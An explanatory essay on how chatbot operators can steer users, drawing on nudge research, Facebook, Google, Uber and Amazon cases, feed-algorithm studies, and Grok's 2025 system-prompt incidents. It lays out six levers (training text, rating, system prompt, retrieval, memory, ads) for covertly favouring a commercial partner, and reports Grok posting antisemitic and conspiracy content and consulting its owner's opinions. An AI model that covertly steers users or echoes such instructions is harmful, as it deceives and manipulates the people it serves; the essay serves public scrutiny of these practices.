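# Nudging by chatbot: how operators can tilt viewpoints and use personal disclosures for advertising

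## Nudges, and what a chatbot operator can change

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Services such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing. The operator, the company that runs the service, decides what the model learns from, what instructions it follows and how the service makes money. Those decisions shape the answers people get about elections or pensions, and so can affect how they vote and where they put their savings. People also tell chatbots a lot about themselves, and an operator that sells advertising can use what they say to choose which ads to show them.

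Companies and governments steered people's choices long before chatbots existed. Much of the vocabulary for describing this comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their term *choice architecture* refers to how options are presented, including their order, wording and timing, and what happens if someone does nothing. A *nudge* is a change to that presentation that predictably alters what people choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, a cafeteria manager can nudge people toward fruit by putting it in front of the chocolate cake, but removing the cake from the menu or doubling its price would not be a nudge.

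Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to serve the people being nudged. In a passage quoted by Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, they defend influence that makes people better off "as judged by themselves" and leaves them free to opt out. But the definition of a nudge does not require that they benefit, and a supermarket that puts its most profitable biscuits at eye level is nudging too. Critics use the term *dark pattern* for an interface that leads users into choices they did not intend or would not make if well informed. *Nudge* also contains an argument that any operator could use in its own defence. Options have to appear in some order, and somebody has to pick it, so Rabin, in a summary of the book, says the question is how best to design choices, since design is unavoidable.

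### From defaults to hypernudges

Retirement saving is the standard example. Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, an account into which a worker pays part of each salary and the employer often adds a matching sum. Thaler told UChicago News that in the early days many workers failed to join, even when the match was generous, because joining meant making a string of decisions in financial jargon. A new employee who did nothing had no pension. The employer can reverse this default by enrolling every new employee at a set contribution and letting anyone leave by returning a form. The plan and the right to stay out of it are unchanged, but people who never get round to deciding now save.

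Inertia only partly explains why defaults work. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists several other explanations from earlier experiments, including that people read a default as an implicit recommendation or use it as a reference point for judging the alternatives. A chatbot often doesn't need to imply a recommendation, because the user has asked for one.

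Defaults can produce large differences in registration rates. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of European countries in which organ-donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumes consent than where people must sign up. Because presumed consent counts people as registered even if they have never considered donating, the gap measures inaction as well as willingness.

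A pension default is the same for all new employees until someone rewrites the form. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) described a more adaptable kind of nudge, the *hypernudge*, which software personalises and continuously updates from data about the person. Yeung compares a speed hump with navigation in Google Maps, neither of which compels the driver. The hump gives every driver, including ambulance drivers, the same reason to slow down. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores a turn, works out a new one from live data on the car's position and the traffic.

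Yeung describes three ways the data flow. The software rearranges a person's options in response to their behavior, the company keeps the resulting data and can use them for other purposes, and patterns across all users influence what each one sees. Hypernudges can also reach far more people. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change by Facebook can affect millions of people. Yeung concludes that hypernudges are extremely powerful, but bases this mainly on how they work. Most trials that have measured nudges tested the static kind.

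### How strong nudges are

Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 published and unpublished studies. Their corrected analysis, which included 447 effects, found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.43, down from 0.45 in the first version. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. At 0.43, the average nudged person scores higher than about 67% of the comparison group, which would be a respectable result for such inexpensive interventions. Nudges that restructured the choice had larger effects than those that reworded information or sent reminders, and defaults averaged 0.62. The same analysis implied that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

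Publication bias can inflate the average effect, because researchers are more likely to write up trials that worked and journals are more likely to accept them. Small trials make this worse, since they reach statistical significance only when the measured effect happens to be large. Mertens and colleagues found signs of the bias and judged it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it severe. They fitted many models of the missing results to the same data. Some models estimate how much less likely a weak result is to be published, and others estimate how much the reported effects grow as trials get less precise. The method gives the most weight to the models that predict the data best. This adjustment reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04.

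The letter's title overstates its results. Across all nudges, the evidence was almost exactly balanced for and against an average effect. It was strongly against an effect for nudges that change information, and moderately against one for reminders and other assistance. For structural nudges, which include defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call that evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected estimate rose to 0.23.

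A second letter, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues' *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), used a different correction and found an average effect of approximately zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both models imply a wide spread of true effects around the near-zero average, and that they reach that average by assuming many unpublished negative results. Among true effects in the expected direction, the mean is still 0.26 under the model behind the 0.04 and 0.44 under the second letter's model. I would not rely on those two figures, because the positive half of any spread centred on zero has a positive mean. They describe how large the effects are when nudges work, but not how often nudges work.

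Some government agencies keep a record of every trial they run, which avoids the problem of missing results. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas in public services, mostly by letter or email. They compared 126 of those trials, covering over 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points, from a base of about 17%, in the nudge-unit trials. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each nudged group, against roughly 10,000 in the government ones. In the final 2022 version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

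Larger syntheses have found similar results. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training in decision skills, and the average effect dropped from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. The best single guess is probably that an ordinary nudge shifts one or two people in a hundred, though effects vary widely and those of defaults are towards the upper end.

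That is still a lot for an operator with a large audience, since 1.4 points of a million users is 14,000 people. DellaVigna and Linos also think their figure is likely a lower bound, because the nudge units could rarely change defaults and because an organisation can test several versions and keep the best. A chatbot operator can set its own defaults and run such tests all the time. However, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option. That would make steering hardest against firm preferences and easiest when a user has only a vague inclination, as people asking for advice often do.

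Telling people about a nudge may not weaken it much. Bruns and colleagues pooled 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with covert ones, and found that the disclosed nudges changed behaviour at least as much. However, 88% of the effects came from defaults and only two of the studies were field studies, so the finding may not apply to a disclosure notice beside a chatbot's answer.

### Six things an operator can change

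The nudge units worked with letters and emails. A chatbot operator has more to work with. Suppose a worker asks a chatbot where to put retirement savings, and the operator has a commercial deal with a fund company, here an invented one called Alder. The operator could favour Alder in any of these places:

- Training text is the writing from which the model first learns. If the operator licenses Alder's investor guides and no other company's, the model will probably know Alder's products in more detail.
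- Post-training comes after that first pass and uses examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. The operator could have its raters give higher marks to answers that recommend funds of the kind Alder sells.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. One added line could tell the model to mention Alder first whenever pensions come up.
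- Retrieved sources are the web pages or documents that many chatbots look up before they answer. If the operator's search tool puts Alder's own page at the top, the model may write its answer from Alder's description of its fees.
- Memory is what the service stores about a user from earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones. A user who once mentioned a fear of losing money could get an answer that dwells on Alder's guaranteed fund.
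- The ad layer is the paid material that the operator places around the answer. An Alder ad could sit below an answer that treats all the fund companies evenly.

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the new wording can apply to every conversation that follows. New training text takes far longer to have an effect, and the effect is harder to predict. Some changes are also easier for users to notice than others. Users can see a labelled ad and check the sources a chatbot lists, but nobody can tell from a single answer what the raters preferred. Outsiders usually have to ask the same question many times, in varied wording, and look for a *lean*, a systematic tendency to favour one side.

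Operators have ordinary reasons to use all six. They filter spam out of training text, post-train models to be polite, put today's date in the system prompt and store a user's allergies so that the chatbot can suggest suitable recipes. A chatbot can also come to favour a viewpoint without anyone intending it, for example if most of the raters share an opinion. The presence of a system prompt or a memory therefore doesn't show whether an operator is steering users. That depends on what it contains and why the operator put it there.

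Memory brings a chatbot close to Yeung's hypernudge. A system prompt that favours Alder gives everyone much the same push, like the speed hump. With stored facts about each user, the model can present the same fund as safe to an anxious saver and as high-yielding to an ambitious one. An operator that also records which version people accept and trains the model on the result has all three of Yeung's data flows.

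### One answer instead of a list

Search engines already raise some of these worries. Yeung notes that a person searching the web could in theory look through hundreds of thousands of results, but will probably visit only those on the first page or two, below the listings companies have paid for. The ranking is a nudge, and a high position in it is worth money. Still, the person can see that there is a list and scroll further down it, and a rival fund company that has dropped down the page can check its position and complain.

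A chatbot usually gives one answer. That answer may name three funds, but the chatbot has already done the comparing, whereas a search engine would have given the user material to compare. The user also cannot see what the model left out. Asking for alternatives takes almost no effort, so the answer technically meets Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, but asking only helps users who suspect there are alternatives worth asking about. Leaving out a fund strains that definition anyway, because users who have never heard of the fund won't choose it, even though nobody has forbidden it or raised its price. Whether the omission is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

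A chatbot can also respond to what the user says, which a ranked list cannot do. If the worker objects that Alder's fees look high, the chatbot can answer that objection and the next one, and keep recommending Alder. The worker can also ask for the case against Alder and get it, which no pension form allows. The nudge trials are a limited guide here because much of what a chatbot produces is argument, and trials of reminder letters or pre-ticked boxes provide little evidence of how far argument can move people.

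## Facebook, Google, Uber and Amazon: steering users before chatbots

Twelve years before ChatGPT appeared, Facebook tested whether a single message could get its users to vote. The trial included 61 million people, while a typical trial by the American nudge units had about 10,000 in each group. Facebook could put the message at the top of a page people were already opening, so it didn't have to write to them.

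### Facebook's voting message

The test included every adult American user who visited Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes three randomly chosen groups. About 60 million people saw a message above their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the home page. The message encouraged them to vote and included a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had pressed it, and up to six profile pictures of friends who had pressed it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

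Someone who presses an "I Voted" button hasn't necessarily voted, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no reminder. The version without faces made no measurable difference, which suggests that friends' example mattered more than the reminder.

The researchers then looked for an effect on people whose friends had received the message. They counted two users as close friends if they interacted on Facebook more often than 80% of the friend pairs in the sample. The average user had 149 Facebook friends, about 10 of them close. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a person became about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect on the person's turnout. Bond and colleagues estimate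 that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. Both figures leave out users whom the researchers couldn't match to a voting record.

These totals are uncertain. The standard error on the 0.39 points is 0.17, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, or roughly 10,000 to 110,000 direct votes. A repeat in the 2012 presidential election makes the result more credible. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) compared users who got a banner and stories about friends' voting with users who got neither. The raw gap of 0.17 points could have been chance, but it rose to 0.24 points and became statistically significant after they adjusted for who had voted in 2010. They estimate 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them from close friends. Campaigns send voters many reminders in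 a presidential year, so one would expect a smaller effect.

Neither experiment was designed to help a candidate. Facebook, which employed some of the researchers, learned that it could change what people do offline. Users could see the message, but they took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*. The researchers published the full results nearly two years after the vote.

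In 2014 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked what would happen if Facebook stopped choosing the groups at random. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, an article in The New Republic, he imagines that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, prefers one candidate and withholds the voting message from users likely to support the other. Facebook could predict this from the pages people "like". The message would be true, and everyone could still vote. Zittrain calls this digital gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party.

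As a rough calculation, suppose a company sends the message to a million users in one closely contested state, and 80% of them actually favour its candidate. If the message raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, 3,900 more people vote. If they split the same way as the whole million, the candidate gains 3,120 votes and the opponent 780, a net gain of 2,340. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But at the low end of the experiment's range, the net gain would be only about 360. Sending such messages selectively could therefore decide an extremely close election, but would make little difference in most others.

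Zittrain's stronger point is that the people with the most reason to complain, those who never got the message, might not know it existed. He contrasts this with January 2012, when Google blacked out the logo on its home page to protest against an anti-piracy bill and every visitor could see the change. Users of a personalised feed have no normal version to compare it with. Zittrain nevertheless opposed a new law against the practice, because he thought American companies had a free-speech right to arrange their content as they wished. He preferred to persuade them to accept duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer.

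### Facebook's mood experiment

Facebook also experimented with hiding posts. For one week in January 2012, it hid some emotional posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether their friends' moods were contagious. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time.

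Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two comparison groups had a similar share of posts left out at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of losing emotional posts from that of losing posts in general. Users could still see all the posts on their friends' own pages.

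The researchers then counted the emotional words in what people wrote themselves. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. The largest effect had a Cohen's *d* of 0.02, compared with the average of 0.43 that Mertens and colleagues reported for published nudges before any correction for missing studies. The researchers argue that even the smallest effect would have altered hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

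Word counts are also a poor measure of mood, because people may hold back a cheerful post when their friends seem gloomy without feeling any worse. The paper argues that simple mimicry can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words, but that effect is among the smallest. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words overall. This result has little to do with contagion, but it is the one of most commercial interest, because a company that sells advertising gains when people stay and post. Facebook had run the test partly to see whether emotional posts are more engaging.

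Users could not tell that posts were missing, and the public found out only from the paper. The paper argued that everyone had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell's ethics board had decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own purposes. After protests, the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, attached a notice to the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research. He stood by the decision to publish, but was concerned that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

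In Facebook's defence, a feed has to leave out most of what friends post, and the company was constantly testing ways of choosing. On this view, the experiment was unusual only in being published. But people who accept that a feed filters posts for relevance haven't agreed to an experiment on their emotions. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said publicly in 2014 that the company "cannot and will not try to control emotions" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2016). The experiment's tiny effects support her claim that it cannot, at least for word choice over a single week.

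*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* suggests that the criticism may be why neither Facebook nor any other major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since. If the criticism made companies more secretive, the lack of later admissions is weak evidence that the practice stopped.

### Search rankings

A search engine can influence people who are looking for information because they haven't made up their minds. The psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this with a mock search engine called Kadoodle. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they asked more than 2,000 American volunteers to use it to choose between the candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, but for some people the pages that favoured one candidate came first. The researchers ran a similar test with more than 2,000 undecided voters in India before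 the 2014 national election.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) reports that biased search rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. Placing one page that favoured the other candidate near the top was one way to hide the bias. In one large experiment, 8.6% of participants noticed that the results were slanted. These people moved even further toward the favoured candidate, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication. That doesn't prove that noticing bias makes people more vulnerable, because those who noticed may have read more of the results.

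In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects to the way Epstein and the press have quoted the headline percentages, which are easy to misread. The percentages measure growth in the favoured candidate's support. If 50 out of 100 undecided people prefer a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift counts as 20%, although only 10 people in 100 have moved. Epstein's statement that rankings can shift "as many as 80%" of voters in some groups sounds as though four in five people changed their minds.

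These experiments also differ greatly from a real election. Reason notes that participants in the early studies spent up to 15 minutes on a foreign contest they knew nothing about. Most voters in a national election have heard about the candidates for months, from opposing campaigns as well as search engines. The Indian experiment partly answers this objection because it used real voters and a current election, but it still measured preferences just after a single search session.

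Epstein has gone much further in public. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) stated that Google shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million in 2024. Such totals depend on Google's real rankings being slanted and on the laboratory effect lasting until election day among people with many other sources of news, and the experiments support neither assumption. Google has denied altering its results to influence political opinion. Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and politics at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Los Angeles Times (*This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left*, 2019) that he was not convinced Republicans were victims, but considered the larger question "extremely important". That seems right,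 because the order of results can influence people who know little about their options, but nobody has reliably counted the votes it has changed.

In shopping, Google was officially found to have favoured its own comparison service, which lists the prices of a product at different shops. Google displayed the service's results in prominent boxes with pictures near the top of the search page. Rival comparison services appeared as plain links, which Google's ranking algorithms could push further down. The rivals lost visitors because of their placement, while Google earned money from merchants whose products people clicked on.

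In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for abusing its dominant position in search. Google appealed, arguing among other things that the Commission had misjudged the link between Google's conduct and its probable effects. The EU's General Court upheld the fine, and the Court of Justice dismissed the final appeal on 10 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). In a passage quoted by the law firm Hammarskiöld (2024), the Court of Justice declined to rule that a dominant company generally breaks the law by favouring its own products. In Google's case, the special circumstances of the market mattered, as did the combination of displaying its own results prominently and demoting those of rivals.

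Google told Euronews (2024) that the judgment concerned "a very specific set of facts" and that its 2017 changes had since sent billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services. Shoppers could see the boxes but could not tell which rival services would otherwise have ranked higher. The practice came to light because rivals noticed the loss of traffic and complained. They had the data and a financial reason to pursue a case that took about 15 years, while a voter who reads slanted results about a candidate has neither.

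### Uber's prompts and Amazon's buttons

Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors, so it couldn't order them to work a shift, but it needed enough cars on the road to keep passengers' waits short. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported how the company tried to get drivers to stay out longer. According to Shen's (2017) summary of the report, *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers*, Uber had employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists and experimented with techniques from video games.

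When a driver tried to log off, Uber's app could show a prompt saying they were only a few dollars short of some earnings figure and asking whether they were sure about going offline. Of the two buttons below the message, the one to keep driving was already highlighted. The prompt relied on people's dislike of stopping just short of a goal, even one that someone else has picked. When a driver reached one figure, the app could suggest another.

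The app also offered drivers their next fare before the current trip had ended, so a driver who might have paused to think about going home already had another passenger waiting. Kelly (2017), in *7 Revelations on How Uber Nudges Its Drivers*, compares this with Netflix, which also makes continuing the default by starting the next episode unless the viewer stops it.

Uber replied that any driver could stop work with a tap on the screen, which was true. Queued fares also reduce drivers' unpaid waiting time. The prompts were nudges by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, since both buttons worked and logging off carried no penalty. But Uber designed them around its own need for cars. Passengers had shorter waits, while each driver gained a fare but faced more competition from the others who stayed on the road. Drivers could see every prompt, but not how Uber had chosen the targets or what it had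 learned from testing the prompts. The public learned of the practice because drivers talked to reporters.

Amazon's sign-up screens for Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other benefits, also relied on people's reluctance to give something up. Customers saw the offer at checkout, when most just wanted to finish buying something. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon over these screens in 2023. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports the agency's allegation that Amazon buried the price and the automatic renewal while labelling the button for declining "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The wording presented declining a subscription as turning down a free gift. On phones, according to *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025), customers had to scroll or tap an arrow to read all the text beneath the "No thanks" link.

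Automatic renewal then worked like the pension default, except that it benefited Amazon, because members who did nothing kept paying. Members who tried to cancel had to go through a process that Amazon had named "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge excludes this design because it makes one option take more time and effort. The design fits the definition of a dark pattern much better.

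The Amazon case differs from the others in its evidence of what people inside the company knew. The FTC's complaint, as summarised by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), refers to internal documents about "accidental" sign-ups. The FTC alleged that employees asked for changes and that executives avoided making them because it would hurt revenue. Other documents came out before the trial, and TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* quotes people at Amazon who called selling subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

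The jury trial began on 22 September 2025, after the judge had rejected several of Amazon's defences. The two sides settled three days later. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) lists a civil penalty of $1 billion, $1.5 billion for customers, and a duty to disclose the terms clearly and get express consent. Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025) quotes Amazon as saying that it and its executives had "always followed the law". The jury never ruled on the allegation that Amazon deceived tens of millions of people.

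Customers could photograph these screens and regulators could reproduce them, so the case was easier to bring than one about rankings would have been. But outsiders still needed Amazon's internal documents to establish what its staff knew about the effects.

### Whether feeds change political opinions

The voting message, the Uber prompts and the Prime screens each pushed users toward a single action. Changing what someone thinks about a war or a politician is probably harder, and the best evidence from before chatbots comes from social media feeds. A feed can list posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most platforms instead use an algorithm that picks and orders posts, often including some from accounts the person doesn't follow. Researchers can switch people from one kind of feed to the other and compare their opinions.

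In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved a random group of users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Companion studies tested other changes, such as showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, and also found no effect on attitudes. Meta could reasonably cite this as evidence that its algorithm wasn't driving people's politics.

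Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out a gap in that reasoning. The users in the 2020 study already had an algorithmic feed. If it had already had a lasting influence on them, turning it off for a few months would change nothing. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

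Around 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the two groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations, so the average person who switched was more conservative than about 55% of those who didn't. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change.

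Among the roughly 3,760 people who started on the algorithm, switching it off had no effect on any of these opinions. This group was three times as large, so a lack of participants can't explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues think it is due to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people started following those accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so the activists' posts would still appear after the algorithm was switched off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't.

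This could also explain the null result at Meta, but that is unproven. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and used the site more for news. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might have affected both their choice of feed and their response to the algorithm. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different content. The experiment does show that turning an algorithm off is a poor test of the effect it had when users were first exposed to it.

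A political tilt also doesn't prove that the owner wanted one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found a tilt before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Twitter had kept a control group, with nearly two million accounts active each day, on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. An algorithm that selects for engagement can favour whichever side produces more engaging posts. In the 2023 experiment, posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as posts in the chronological one.

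X gained from the algorithm because users who switched to it became more active on the site, and conservative activists gained followers. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modeled a chronological feed and found that it would usually reduce activity, although activity rose in about a third of the months covered. Users could see which feed they were on, but not which posts the algorithm had promoted or demoted for them. Gauthier and colleagues found this out without X's cooperation by paying participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

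In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's X feeds for a week during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored political posts for hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. The extension moved posts expressing these attitudes down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer of the posts ended up about 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up about 2.5 points colder than theirs.

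A shift of two degrees is small, though the researchers equate it to about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. The intervention lasted one week, and they did not establish how long the shift lasts. The result is consistent with the null findings from 2020, because this intervention picked out the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas a chronological feed changes everything at once. About three quarters of participants said the extension did not affect their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in how much people used the site. A platform could make the same adjustment in either direction, and few users would be likely to notice.

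## Grok: changing a chatbot's answers through its instructions

Grok, the chatbot that X users can call up by tagging it in a post, writes its own replies, while X's feed algorithm can only choose among posts that people have already written. Grok's operator can change its replies by editing a page of instructions. Elon Musk owns X and founded xAI, the company that launched Grok in 2023. xAI had become SpaceXSI by November 2026, when *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported on its coding tool. Grok's instructions changed several times during 2025, and outsiders could follow the changes more closely than usual because Grok replies in public and xAI let users read the instructions.

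### From a text file to an answer

A system prompt is ordinary prose stored on the operator's servers. When a user sends a message, the operator's software joins several pieces of text into one. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* lists these pieces as the company's instructions, the chat history and the user's own words. The software can also add search results or stored facts about the user.

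The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. Each calculation uses all the preceding tokens, so a sentence in the system prompt can affect every word of the reply. Post-training strengthens this effect by rewarding models for following instructions in the system prompt.

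The model stays the same when its instructions change. It retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software has to insert the instructions every time. New instructions therefore take effect quickly, whether in a thousand conversations or ten million.

This method is fast but imprecise. A sentence added to the instructions shifts the probabilities of a chatbot's possible answers in every conversation, including those on subjects its author never considered, whereas a conventional spam filter acts only on messages that meet its conditions. The software that assembles the instructions can also include some that nobody meant to use.

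### Two changes that xAI disowned

In February 2025 an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instructions for Grok 3, then the current model. VentureBeat reported that they included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok can search the web before answering, so this instruction limited the sources it used. A user asking who spread the most misinformation could get an answer based only on the remaining sources, without knowing that any had been excluded.

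Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Its openness about its prompts helped, since a company that hid them could have kept such a line for months. But if Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could, without a colleague's approval, change what Grok told everyone.

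A second unapproved change followed in May. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone modified the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to answer harmless questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about a campaign to exterminate the country's white population. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, these public replies continued for several hours.

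xAI called the modification unauthorised and said it had broken company rules, but did not name the person responsible or disclose the exact wording. When users asked Grok, it described an instruction to accept the claim as real and bring it up even when the question was unrelated. That would explain the replies, but chatbots sometimes invent such details. xAI promised closer monitoring and a check on changes to the prompt. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reports that it also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and track code.

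### "Politically incorrect" answers

The next change was xAI's own policy. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", and over that weekend the company added several lines to its published instructions. In one, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In another, it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on the morning of 8 July.

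By the end of that day, Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and temporarily switched off the bot's replies. Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI instead blamed an update to the surrounding software at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought back obsolete instructions for 16 hours.

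Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of Grok's instructions. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. If Grok matched the tone of a hateful post, its reply would be hateful too. xAI said these lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases for the sake of engagement.

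The timing supports xAI's account, because the published line had been active for about two days before the worst posts. xAI also restored the permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July, and the chronology in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* includes no second episode. However, both sets of instructions were active on 8 July and both encouraged Grok to offend, so the published line may have contributed. Outsiders couldn't settle the question from the prompts on GitHub, because the wording xAI blamed had never appeared there.

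### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

Grok 4 came out that same week, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requesting a one-word answer. On his first attempt, it searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)", which he could see because Grok displays its searches along with its answers.

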